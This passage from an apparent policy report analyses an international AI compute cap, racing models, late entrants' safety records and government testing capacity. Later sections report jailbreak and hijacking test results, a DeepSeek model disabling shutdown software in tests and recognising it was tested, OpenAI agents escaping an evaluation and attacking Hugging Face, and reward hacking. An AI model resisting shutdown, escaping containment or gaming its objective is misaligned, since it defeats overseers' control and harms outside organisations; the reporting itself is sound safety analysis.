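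Intelsat provides some evidence of what happens when an agreement closes entry and later opens it. The interim agreements barred separate regional systems. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but lacked the technology, so they negotiated for a better position within Intelsat. The 1973 agreements included a procedure for allowing separate systems, and Intelsat faced domestic competitors in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. According to Forethought, competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut prices, and poorer countries benefited too because its rules forbade charging different customers different prices.

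Still, incumbents kept considerable influence. The American telephone company AT&T had planned its own global network, and the US government created COMSAT partly to prevent an AT&T monopoly. Yet telecommunications carriers received half of COMSAT's shares and six of its 15 board seats. Intelsat is only one case, and a satellite cannot be copied and stolen as a model can, but the case suggests that an AI agreement with closed entry should include a procedure for admitting newcomers and a rule on equal prices from the start, before the first licence holders have an advantage to protect.

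### Whether anyone should be exempt from the cap

The MAGIC consortium would train models that the agreement forbids to everyone else, a problem that a quota below the ceiling avoids. A critic in the online discussion of Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty called this exemption a very bad idea. The objection extends the dilemma behind a universal ceiling. If a level is safe, countries will want to reach it for their own purposes, but if it might not be safe, the consortium should not reach it either, however tight its security.

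The critic also had a political objection. People can accept a rule with no exceptions if everyone would be in danger without it. They are much less likely to accept that a more responsible group will build a dangerous system they may not control. Every government that considered itself responsible could also ask for an exemption.

Supporters of the consortium can reply that the danger of a training run depends partly on how the developer carries it out. *Taking control* argues that a global cap would let MAGIC do its research without being drawn into a race. MAGIC could pause for a year without being overtaken, keep its models off the internet and accept supervision that a company would resist.

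Suppose, for illustration, that every run above the cap carries a 1% chance of disaster whoever does it, and a further 4% from haste and poor security. If ten competing developers each did one run, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A consortium that did a single run without haste or poor security would face only a 1% chance. But if the unavoidable risk were 30%, even that careful first run would carry a 30% chance of disaster. Scher and colleagues believe that current methods cannot make a superintelligence safe. If they are right, limiting the number of developers is not an adequate answer at that level of capability.

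It also fails if the consortium still has competitors. A large state outside the agreement, or a suspected secret project, would give members a reason to hurry. Members' own interests might too, because the Intelsat design pays investors a share of the profits, and they would earn nothing from a model that stayed in testing for another five years.

Poor management would remove the advantage as well. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) warns that a centralised project without enough caution and security could damage national security. Leaks are a particular danger for MAGIC, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to look for ways to get the same capability from smaller models. They admit that others could apply these methods to the largest models. A single leak of these methods could make every developer below the cap more capable, including those with no safety programme.

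If the consortium showed that it could control a stronger model, excluded developers would ask why the cap still applied to them. The consortium could answer that it had shown only that the model was safe in a guarded building with trained staff, and that terrorists could still misuse a stolen copy. That would justify keeping the model there, but excluded states would then have to rely on the consortium for access as long as the danger of misuse lasted.

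## Whether more developers make a race more dangerous

A licence quota is worth its drawbacks only if extra developers add danger. Competition could push each developer to take less care, and even if everyone stayed equally careful, more developers would mean more chances for one of them to fail. Researchers have modelled both effects. But nearly all their models of competition describe a race to build a very powerful AI first, and a compute cap would change what developers are racing for.

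### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later work has built on. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

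Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins. At e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If µ is 1, the least skilled team can match the most skilled by dropping every precaution. If µ is 10, doing so makes up only a tenth of the difference in skill.

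Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They consider three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows everyone's.

In the first case, suppose two teams both choose safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, its risk rises by ε, for an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(2e).

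With n teams, the gain from cutting safety stays the same, but the expected loss falls to ε/n because the team had only a 1/n chance of winning. The equilibrium becomes s = µ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Extra rivals make a team less careful because it is less likely to be the one that builds the AI and runs the risk.

The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas for all three cases, at maximum enmity (e = 1).

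| µ | Nobody knows: 2 teams | Nobody knows: 5 teams | Each knows its own: 2 teams | Each knows its own: 5 teams | Everyone knows all: 2 teams | Everyone knows all: 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 67% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 33% | 67% | 42% | 67% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 17% | 19% | 39% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 10% | 22% |

When no team knows any team's capability, adding teams raises the risk only once there are more than µ/e of them. Below that number, every team chooses complete safety. When all teams know each other's capabilities, adding teams always raises the risk, because the leader bases its level of safety on its lead over the second team, and that lead is usually smaller when there are more teams.

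Adding teams can lower the risk only when each team knows just its own capability. A team of any given skill still takes less care when it has more rivals. But if µ is high, only the less skilled teams take risks, and in a larger field the winner is less likely to be one of them. At maximum enmity, five teams are safer than two once µ passes about 7.3, where the risk is already below 2.5%. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer at a µ of about 3.8, where the risk is about 5%. Adding teams therefore lowers the risk only in races that are already fairly safe. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, and that dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

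### When luck can decide the winner

In this model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model a race between two states and vary how decisive it is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more.

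Decisiveness also changes how information about rivals' capabilities affects safety. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In one simulation, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reached 6 on the model's scale, and more dangerous above that. Secrecy can also cause a race by mistake. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

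The model has only two states, so it cannot show the effect of adding more. In the basic version only the winner can cause a disaster, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's precautions matter. Both states then take less care, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. A frontier with many developers resembles this second race, since any of them could cause a disaster with its own AI model.

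### Recent models with more developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) varies the number of developers directly. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

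| Number of labs | Share of compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% (the maximum allowed) | 81% |

Gan takes the 75% figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example and fits the model to it, so the useful result is how the risk changes as labs enter or leave. Labs race harder when there are more of them because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the hazard its speed creates, and because each new rival is one more competitor it can take the prize from.

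These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds a fixed hazard, labs may spend less on capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, up to five, the most that Gan tests.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, so AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Giving every firm more resources makes AGI safer on one side of that number and more dangerous on the other. Limits on what each firm can spend could therefore help or harm, depending on how many firms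 there are.

The number of developers matters less if they can watch one another. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep improving a technology until they choose to stop for good. If each immediately sees the other stop, both stop by the point where the danger of continuing outweighs the profit even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A footnote extends this result to any number of firms. But if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, and they certainly will if they distrust each other enough.

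Fudenberg and Koh analyse distrust between only two firms, but distrust would probably grow with the number of rivals. Suppose a developer thinks each rival independently has a 5% chance of being the kind that never stops. It can be 95% confident that a single rival will stop, 81% confident that all four of four rivals will, and 23% confident that all 29 of 29 will.

### More chances for one bad decision

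More developers can add danger even without a race. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everyone. All members want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge the step. The most optimistic member decides for the group, and in a larger group that member is more likely to be badly wrong. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin thought a few would do little harm, and the rabbits became one of the country's worst pests.

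If each of N developers has an independent chance p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, this is about 5% for five developers and 26% for 30. The same formula applies to accidents. It assumes that each developer's level of care stays the same as rivals join, but in the racing models it falls. If competition raised the chance for each of 30 developers from 1% to 2%, the combined chance would rise from 26% to 45%.

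Hard decisions make the unilateralist's curse much worse. In one example by Bostrom and colleagues, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful step for a good one. In a group of four, someone takes the step about half the time, and in a group of 30, someone almost always does.

Developers' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since late entrants copy so much from the leaders. If 30 developers all rely on one safety technique that has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, the chance of at least one failure is 1%, compared with about 26% if each developer had an independent 1% risk. But the shared flaw would make all 30 models fail together. If half of each developer's 1% risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the chance of at least one failure would be about 14%.

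The expected number of failures is about the same in all these cases. Shared methods are therefore better if a single failure would be catastrophic, because they make it less likely that anything fails. They are worse if society could survive one bad model by relying on the others. The case for many independent developers depends on society being able to do that, and it is weaker if catch-up is mostly copying.

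Members of the group can also correct for the unilateralist's curse. A developer considering whether to publish a risky method might ask why nobody else has published it, and demand stronger evidence before going ahead. The group could instead vote on whether to publish. National laws are not enough, since the most permissive country could still allow what the others forbid. A participant in the discussion of *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that the reasoning behind individual correction fails if people's errors are not independent.

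In a published reply, Armstrong (2016) argued that society often gains when people pursue projects that most others think worthless, as entrepreneurs do. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past. This is a reasonable defence of experiments that do little harm if they fail, but a weak defence of publishing a dangerous model, which cannot be undone.

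The curse can also work in reverse. If any one member can block a useful step, such as lowering the compute cap in response to a new method, the member least worried about the method decides for everyone.

### How a cap changes the incentives

A compute cap that holds puts any goal above its ceiling out of reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a definite goal, and that countries do not race for gross domestic product in this sense. For states, the goal of an AI race would be enough power to dominate all the others. If nobody can gain that much, losing is less frightening, because the losers may catch up in time. A low ceiling would give developers much less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, but if the ceiling were as high as Plan A's, the first to reach it might still gain a great deal before the others did.

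In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a cap would act like a reduction in enmity, since a rival's success harms a team less if the team can soon have an equally good model. But when nobody knows any team's capability, safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. With µ = 1, five teams at maximum enmity face an 80% chance of disaster. If a cap cut enmity to 0.2, all five would choose complete safety. But if the cap also raised the number of teams to 30, the risk would be 1 − 1/(0.2 × 30), or 83%. A cap that multiplies the number of teams by six has to cut enmity to a sixth to keep each team as careful as before.

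Gan's model has the same problem. With three labs, making the prize independent of speed cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. But each lab still ignores most of the danger it creates for the others, and this gets worse as labs join. A lab speeds up until the hazard added by saving one more month reaches a threshold. For three labs competing for the prize, that threshold is 8.3%. Without the competition, it is 0.25% times the number of labs, or 0.75% for three labs and 7.5% for 30. Thirty labs that weren't competing for the prize would therefore go almost as fast as three that were. This stretches the formula far beyond the five labs that Gan tests, but it suggests that removing the competition for the prize would not be enough if the number of developers grew freely.

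The level of the cap could matter more than either effect. Gan's figures cover a race from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with three-quarters of the hazard in the second half. If a cap stopped three racing labs halfway, the chance of catastrophe before they reached it would be about 29%, compared with 75% over the full race. Using the models would still carry some danger afterwards, though in Gan's calibration each further year of safety research cuts the remaining hazard by almost two-thirds.

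The table shows which assumptions would survive under a cap that holds.

| Model | Still true under a cap | No longer true, or less so |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A developer can save time by taking less care | One winner takes the prize, and only the winner can cause a disaster |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The precautions of those who come second matter too | A small lead can decide who dominates |
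| Gan | Each developer ignores most of the danger it creates for others | Labs continue until their AI surpasses human scientists |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms divide their resources between speed and safety | The first to reach AGI wins, unless the ceiling is high enough for AGI |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Developers stop more readily if they can see others stop | Stopping is permanent and ends the danger |
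| Bostrom and colleagues | Any one developer can release a dangerous model or method | Any one developer may freely decide to train a stronger model |

### How racing could return

Late entrants might still rush to reach the ceiling set by the compute cap. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a simplified race and found that falling behind led them to develop less safely, which is a warning about developers that start out behind. Catching up can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, finds that a follower that is only moderately hostile to the leader uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

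A compute cap that doesn't limit the number of developers should ease the pressure to race, because a developer that arrives a year late can still train a model of the same size. A licence quota could bring that pressure back. If there were only five licences and they went to the first five developers to qualify, the sixth would get nothing, so developers would again have a reason to hurry. An authority that wanted a quota without a race would have to award licences another way, such as by auction or on safety record.

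Competition to sell products would continue under any cap. Developers with similar models would have to compete on price, features and launch dates, which would put pressure on safety testing because tests delay launches. The stakes would be lower than in a race for dominance, since customers can change suppliers, but there could be many more competitors. Gan's model leaves out sales revenue, so its result that risk is low without a prize does not account for this pressure.

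Developers would also keep competing to find better methods. Plan A's remedy is to publish those methods, and Gan's model supports this. In the model, if every lab published its findings immediately, all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so part of the incentive to race would remain.

The end of the cap may be the most dangerous time. A developer that sees a 10% chance each year that the agreement will collapse should expect a 41% chance of collapse within five years, so it has good reason to collect chips and plan larger runs in order to move first. Catch-up would make the race that followed worse, because years at a common ceiling would bring developers close together, and they would know this from inspections. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety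 level at maximum enmity equals its lead over the second team, up to a limit of 1. Cutting the lead from 0.5 to 0.1 would therefore raise the risk of disaster from 50% to 90%. Governments could reduce the danger by raising the ceiling in small steps, so that taking any one step first was worth little.

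## Safety practice and regulatory capacity among late entrants

In the racing models, every developer has the same reasons to take care or cut corners. In practice some companies are more careful than others, and a common objection to catch-up is that the late arrivals are the least careful. If so, the earlier estimate of a 26% chance of at least one failure among 30 developers is too low, because it assumed a 1% risk for each. If only five are that careful and the other 25 each have a 3% risk, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^5 × 0.97^25, or about 56%.

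### What companies publish about safety

The broadest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. The institute also sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table gives the overall scores and the scores for three of the six areas.

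| Company | Home | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | No |
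| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The three leaders average 2.3, and the other six average 0.75. The gap is much smaller for current harms, which covers safety benchmark results and the record of real incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba come close to OpenAI and Google DeepMind in this category and do better than Meta and xAI. They are furthest behind on risk assessment, where the experts had little published testing to judge.

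The institute relied mainly on public documents, so a careful company that disclosed little would get a poor grade. The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, as is endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. The scores therefore partly measure a company's willingness to engage with the institute and its concerns.

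Some late entrants look better in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed in 2023 that companies publish rules for handling severe risks. By December 2025 twelve had done so, none of them Chinese. METR checked the policies for nine elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. The policy of G42, from the United Arab Emirates, has all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. South Korea's Naver has five and Canada's Cohere has four.

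Counting the elements of a safety policy does not measure their quality or whether the company acts on them. G42's policy covers biological and cyber threats but not the danger that an AI system escapes human control. METR also counted Anthropic's promise to halt development under certain conditions, a promise Anthropic has since weakened. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened theirs too, and that some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. A follower with no policy can therefore lower the leaders' standards as well as its own.

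Chinese companies publish few safety results that outsiders could check. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

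SemiAnalysis gave no American figure for comparison, and the companies may have run tests without publishing them. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's result to its smaller versions, which lowers the share. It also warned against ranking companies by these percentages, because the companies name and count their versions differently.

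The leaders publish far more, but their testing has gaps too. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that no company had run trials to see whether people could do more harm with its current flagship model than without it. Almost none had their safety evaluations reviewed independently. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

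### How the models respond to harmful requests

Direct tests of models depend less on what companies choose to publish. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task (hijacking).

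CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the result. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of using DeepSeek's service, so the tests excluded any filters the company adds there. Still, the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as bias.

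A newer Chinese model, released in June 2026 and covered in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), did better. CAISI gave it 30 malicious cyber requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the model refused most of them both times. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building working software exploits without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

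The American models in this comparison ran with the filters that their developers add for the public, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its service. Z.ai's service might therefore be safer than the results suggest. But the test probably understates the risk of GLM-5.2 being misused, because anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the model's trained refusals.

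The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. *AI Under Heaven* reports that UK AISI also found that a user could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again.

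Government testers have not always checked safeguards. In late 2025 CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for capability, censorship and adoption, and in April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost. Neither evaluation tested resistance to misuse, so the record does not show whether either company's safeguards improved from one model to the next.

Late entrants' models also differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports tests by Holistic AI, a commercial vendor, in which Claude and the Chinese model MiniMax M2 resisted every jailbreak. Kimi K2 resisted 42%. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models resisted 84% and 32%, a wider gap than the one between Claude and most of the Chinese models. A DeepSeek model resisted 87%. This seems to contradict CAISI's figures, but the two groups tested different versions with different prompts.

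The Beijing organisation Fangcun AI has looked at a different danger, that an AI agent resists its operators. It ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems on several tests. Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek. It cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test.

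### Protecting weights and admitting outside testers

Nobody has published a good comparison of how well companies guard their model weights. The Future of Life Institute could not assess this because companies rarely disclose their security spending or practices. METR found commitments on weight security in eleven of the twelve policies it reviewed, all but Naver's, but a company that makes such a commitment may still be unable to stop a determined spy.

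Late entrants that publish their weights have had little reason to learn how to protect them from theft, since anyone can download the weights once a model is released. If open weights were banned for models at the compute cap, companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot would immediately need to protect valuable models from skilled thieves, and they would have less practice at this than their American rivals. Even those rivals had not reached the third of RAND's five security levels by 2024.

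Openness makes outside testing easier. METR lists its evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, and its three reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. METR could test the DeepSeek and Qwen models without permission because their weights were public. A partnership can give testers more access. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured the full capabilities of three closed American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which the developers had to enable. If late entrants stopped publishing weights and didn't start cooperating with evaluators, outsiders would know less about their models than they do now.

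### Whether lateness is the cause

Companies at the frontier have better safety records than those behind it, but this does not prove that being behind makes a company careless. Most of the low scorers trail the leaders, but they also differ from them in several other ways. Their scores can't be explained by a late founding, since Z.ai was founded in 2019, two years before Anthropic.

Jurisdiction seems to explain little of the difference in late entrants' safety grades. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, the three Western companies (Meta, xAI and Mistral) average 0.77 and the three Chinese companies 0.74. Mistral comes last even though it is subject to the European Union's AI Act. Chinese rules still seem to affect individual grades, since the reviewers attributed much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings to regulation and little to the companies' own leadership on safety.

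Money alone doesn't explain the scores either. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, yet it scored only 1.32. Z.ai, whose 2025 revenue CAISI puts at $105 million, scored higher than xAI. A very small developer could lack the staff for expensive tests, but none of the companies in the index is that small.

Open release accounts for part of the gap. UK AISI points out that a company running a closed model can watch for misuse, fix its safeguards, cut off users and withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. A company can still test a model before publishing its weights, however, and the American models that CAISI compared with DeepSeek's included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

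That leaves the choices of each company's managers, which are hard to measure but can change quickly. In the six months before the 2026 index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In the past, companies that were ahead did not always get good grades. The forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* quotes IEEE Spectrum as reporting that Anthropic got a C in the 2024 index, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got D+ or lower.

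Capability may also be part of the cause. The leaders were the first to build models that could help with serious cyberattacks, so they had to test for this first. Late entrants may or may not start similar testing when their models become as dangerous, and nine companies are too few to tell. The pressure of being behind probably also contributes, since people who fell behind in the experimental race described earlier took more risks. But nothing in the record suggests that late entrants have to be careless, and G42's policy and MiniMax's test results suggest that they don't.

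### The leaders' own failures in 2026

The two companies with the highest scores both lost control of AI agents in 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

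METR investigated, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests went back to April, and a malicious software package that one of the models created ran on 15 systems. In September, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, The Indian Express reports.

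The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before these disclosures, so the companies' grades do not reflect them. The incidents weaken any claim that an early start and a detailed safety policy are enough to keep agents under control. But they do not show that the leaders are less careful than the followers, because more capable agents are harder to contain.

Late entrants may have had similar incidents without telling anyone. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched the technical papers of Chinese labs and found agents that had used network access their test environments already allowed and in some cases crashed the lab's own systems. None of the papers described an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or damaged someone else's computers. They did describe reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score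 well, which OpenAI blamed for its own incident. A team at Alibaba called it "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". Late entrants that catch up in capability can therefore expect the same problem.

### What governments can check

To supervise a frontier developer, a state needs access to the developer's models, people who can test them, and legal power to act on the findings. The United States and Britain have people who can do the testing. CAISI and UK AISI build private tests that developers cannot train for, and they published joint results on Kimi K3 a week after its release.

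The American government has also shown that it can act against an AI company. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive in June 2026 ordering Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. Export controls were not designed for AI safety, and the department used them only after Anthropic had trained and released the model. Developers' routine duties come mainly from state law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York and Illinois have passed related laws. Colville notes that no comprehensive federal rule guarantees that the public hears about incidents.

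The European Union can rely on its AI Act. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice must set measurable risk levels, including at least one that their model has not reached.

China tests AI models and has binding rules, but the rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users. SemiAnalysis found, according to The Indian Express, that the country's AI Safety Governance Framework describes models deceiving evaluators and hiding capabilities but imposes no duties tied to how capable a model is. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and found serious risks, but kept most of the results anonymous. Companies must report serious security incidents to the authorities, so Chinese officials may know a good deal that other countries do not.

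Other likely entrants start with less safety practice and regulatory capacity. When the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, the founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Naver, Cohere and Mistral are based in founding member countries, but G42 is not. No Gulf state was a founding member, although the Gulf states can afford very large data centres. Membership is little evidence of an institute's staffing or legal powers, but a state without an institute would probably have to rely on a company's own account of its models.

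Small states face a further problem when their only frontier developer is a national champion. The government that is supposed to halt a dangerous training run may have paid for the data centre, and the engineers able to judge the danger may all work for the company. Larger states can have this conflict too, as Lutnick's remark about DeepSeek suggests, but the United States has several companies and many independent researchers who can disagree with the government in public.

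### Safety conditions for reaching the ceiling

An agreement could require a late entrant to meet safety conditions before training up to the ceiling. Belfield's chip agreement would apply such conditions to states, and ControlAI's licences would apply them to developers. How well the conditions worked would depend on what they measured.

The simplest condition is a written safety policy. G42 would qualify today and other companies could within months, so this condition would exclude almost no company for long. Having a policy would also be weak evidence that a company's practices are safe. A condition based on expert ratings would be stricter. With a pass mark of 2.0 on the Future of Life Institute's scale, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would qualify. If the agreement instead required a C in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more powerful AI, all nine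 rated companies would fail, because the highest grade in that category is D+.

Test results would be fairer to newcomers, since a company could pass by improving its model, whatever its history or reputation. GLM-5.2 would do well on hijacking and badly on biology, and Z.ai would know what to fix. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, as Fangcun suspected of DeepSeek's. Passing a test of refusals also gives little protection if the company then publishes the weights, so the agreement would have to set conditions on release.

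Shared tools would make such tests cheaper. CAISI already ran many of its evaluations on Inspect, a testing system from UK AISI that anyone can use. But developers should not choose the tests. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI, using some tests that were not public, put it about eight months behind. An agreement would therefore need a stock of secret tests, held by people all the parties trusted.

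States with too few experts could share a regulator as well as its tools. Whether developers could afford safety work depends heavily on the ceiling. Suppose adequate testing, security and monitoring cost each developer $30 million a year. This adds 1.5% to the $2 billion rental cost of a run at 10^27 FLOP, but more than doubles the $20 million cost of a run at 10^25. The same safety conditions would therefore exclude many of the developers that could otherwise enter under a low ceiling.

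Pooling would reduce the burden. If 30 developers shared one $30 million testing team, each would pay $1 million, or 5% of the cost of a run at the lower ceiling. Each company would still have to guard its own weights, and the team would need enough people to test models from 30 developers. It would also need staff from rival countries, since China would not accept a verdict from CAISI alone, and the United States would not accept one from CAICT. The joint work on Kimi K3 shows that two institutes can test a model together, but those institutes belong to close allies. According to AI Under Heaven, states were joining the World AI Cooperation Organization around the time of a July 2026 conference in Shanghai. That organization might host shared testing if Western states were willing to join.

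The leaders could save late entrants time by sharing their safety methods, such as test procedures, examples of attacks and designs for filters that block dangerous requests. However, filters that run on a company's servers would not protect models whose weights are published, and the leaders might withhold techniques that also improve their products. Public money could pay for the transfer, much as Plan A proposes for safety research.

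The main objection to entry conditions is that those already inside can write them to keep others out. They could demand a safety record at the frontier, which no newcomer has, or let only evaluators from the founding states approve a model. Even a standard written in good faith could keep others out if it was based on the practices of American companies, such as publishing long framework documents, and gave no credit for reports made privately to a government.

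An agreement could limit this abuse by fixing the pass marks in advance, allowing newcomers to retake the tests, and letting them appeal to a panel that no single state controlled. Applying the same conditions to the leaders would matter more. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI would have had to stop training near the ceiling until outside testers were satisfied with its containment. The United States might resist that, but China would have little reason to accept tests that could keep Moonshot below the ceiling but not OpenAI.

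## Whether more holders of ceiling-level models means more misuse

Safety conditions on late entrants govern what developers do, but misuse also depends on who else can use their models. Those users could include dishonest customers, thieves, anyone who downloads published weights, and the developer's own government.

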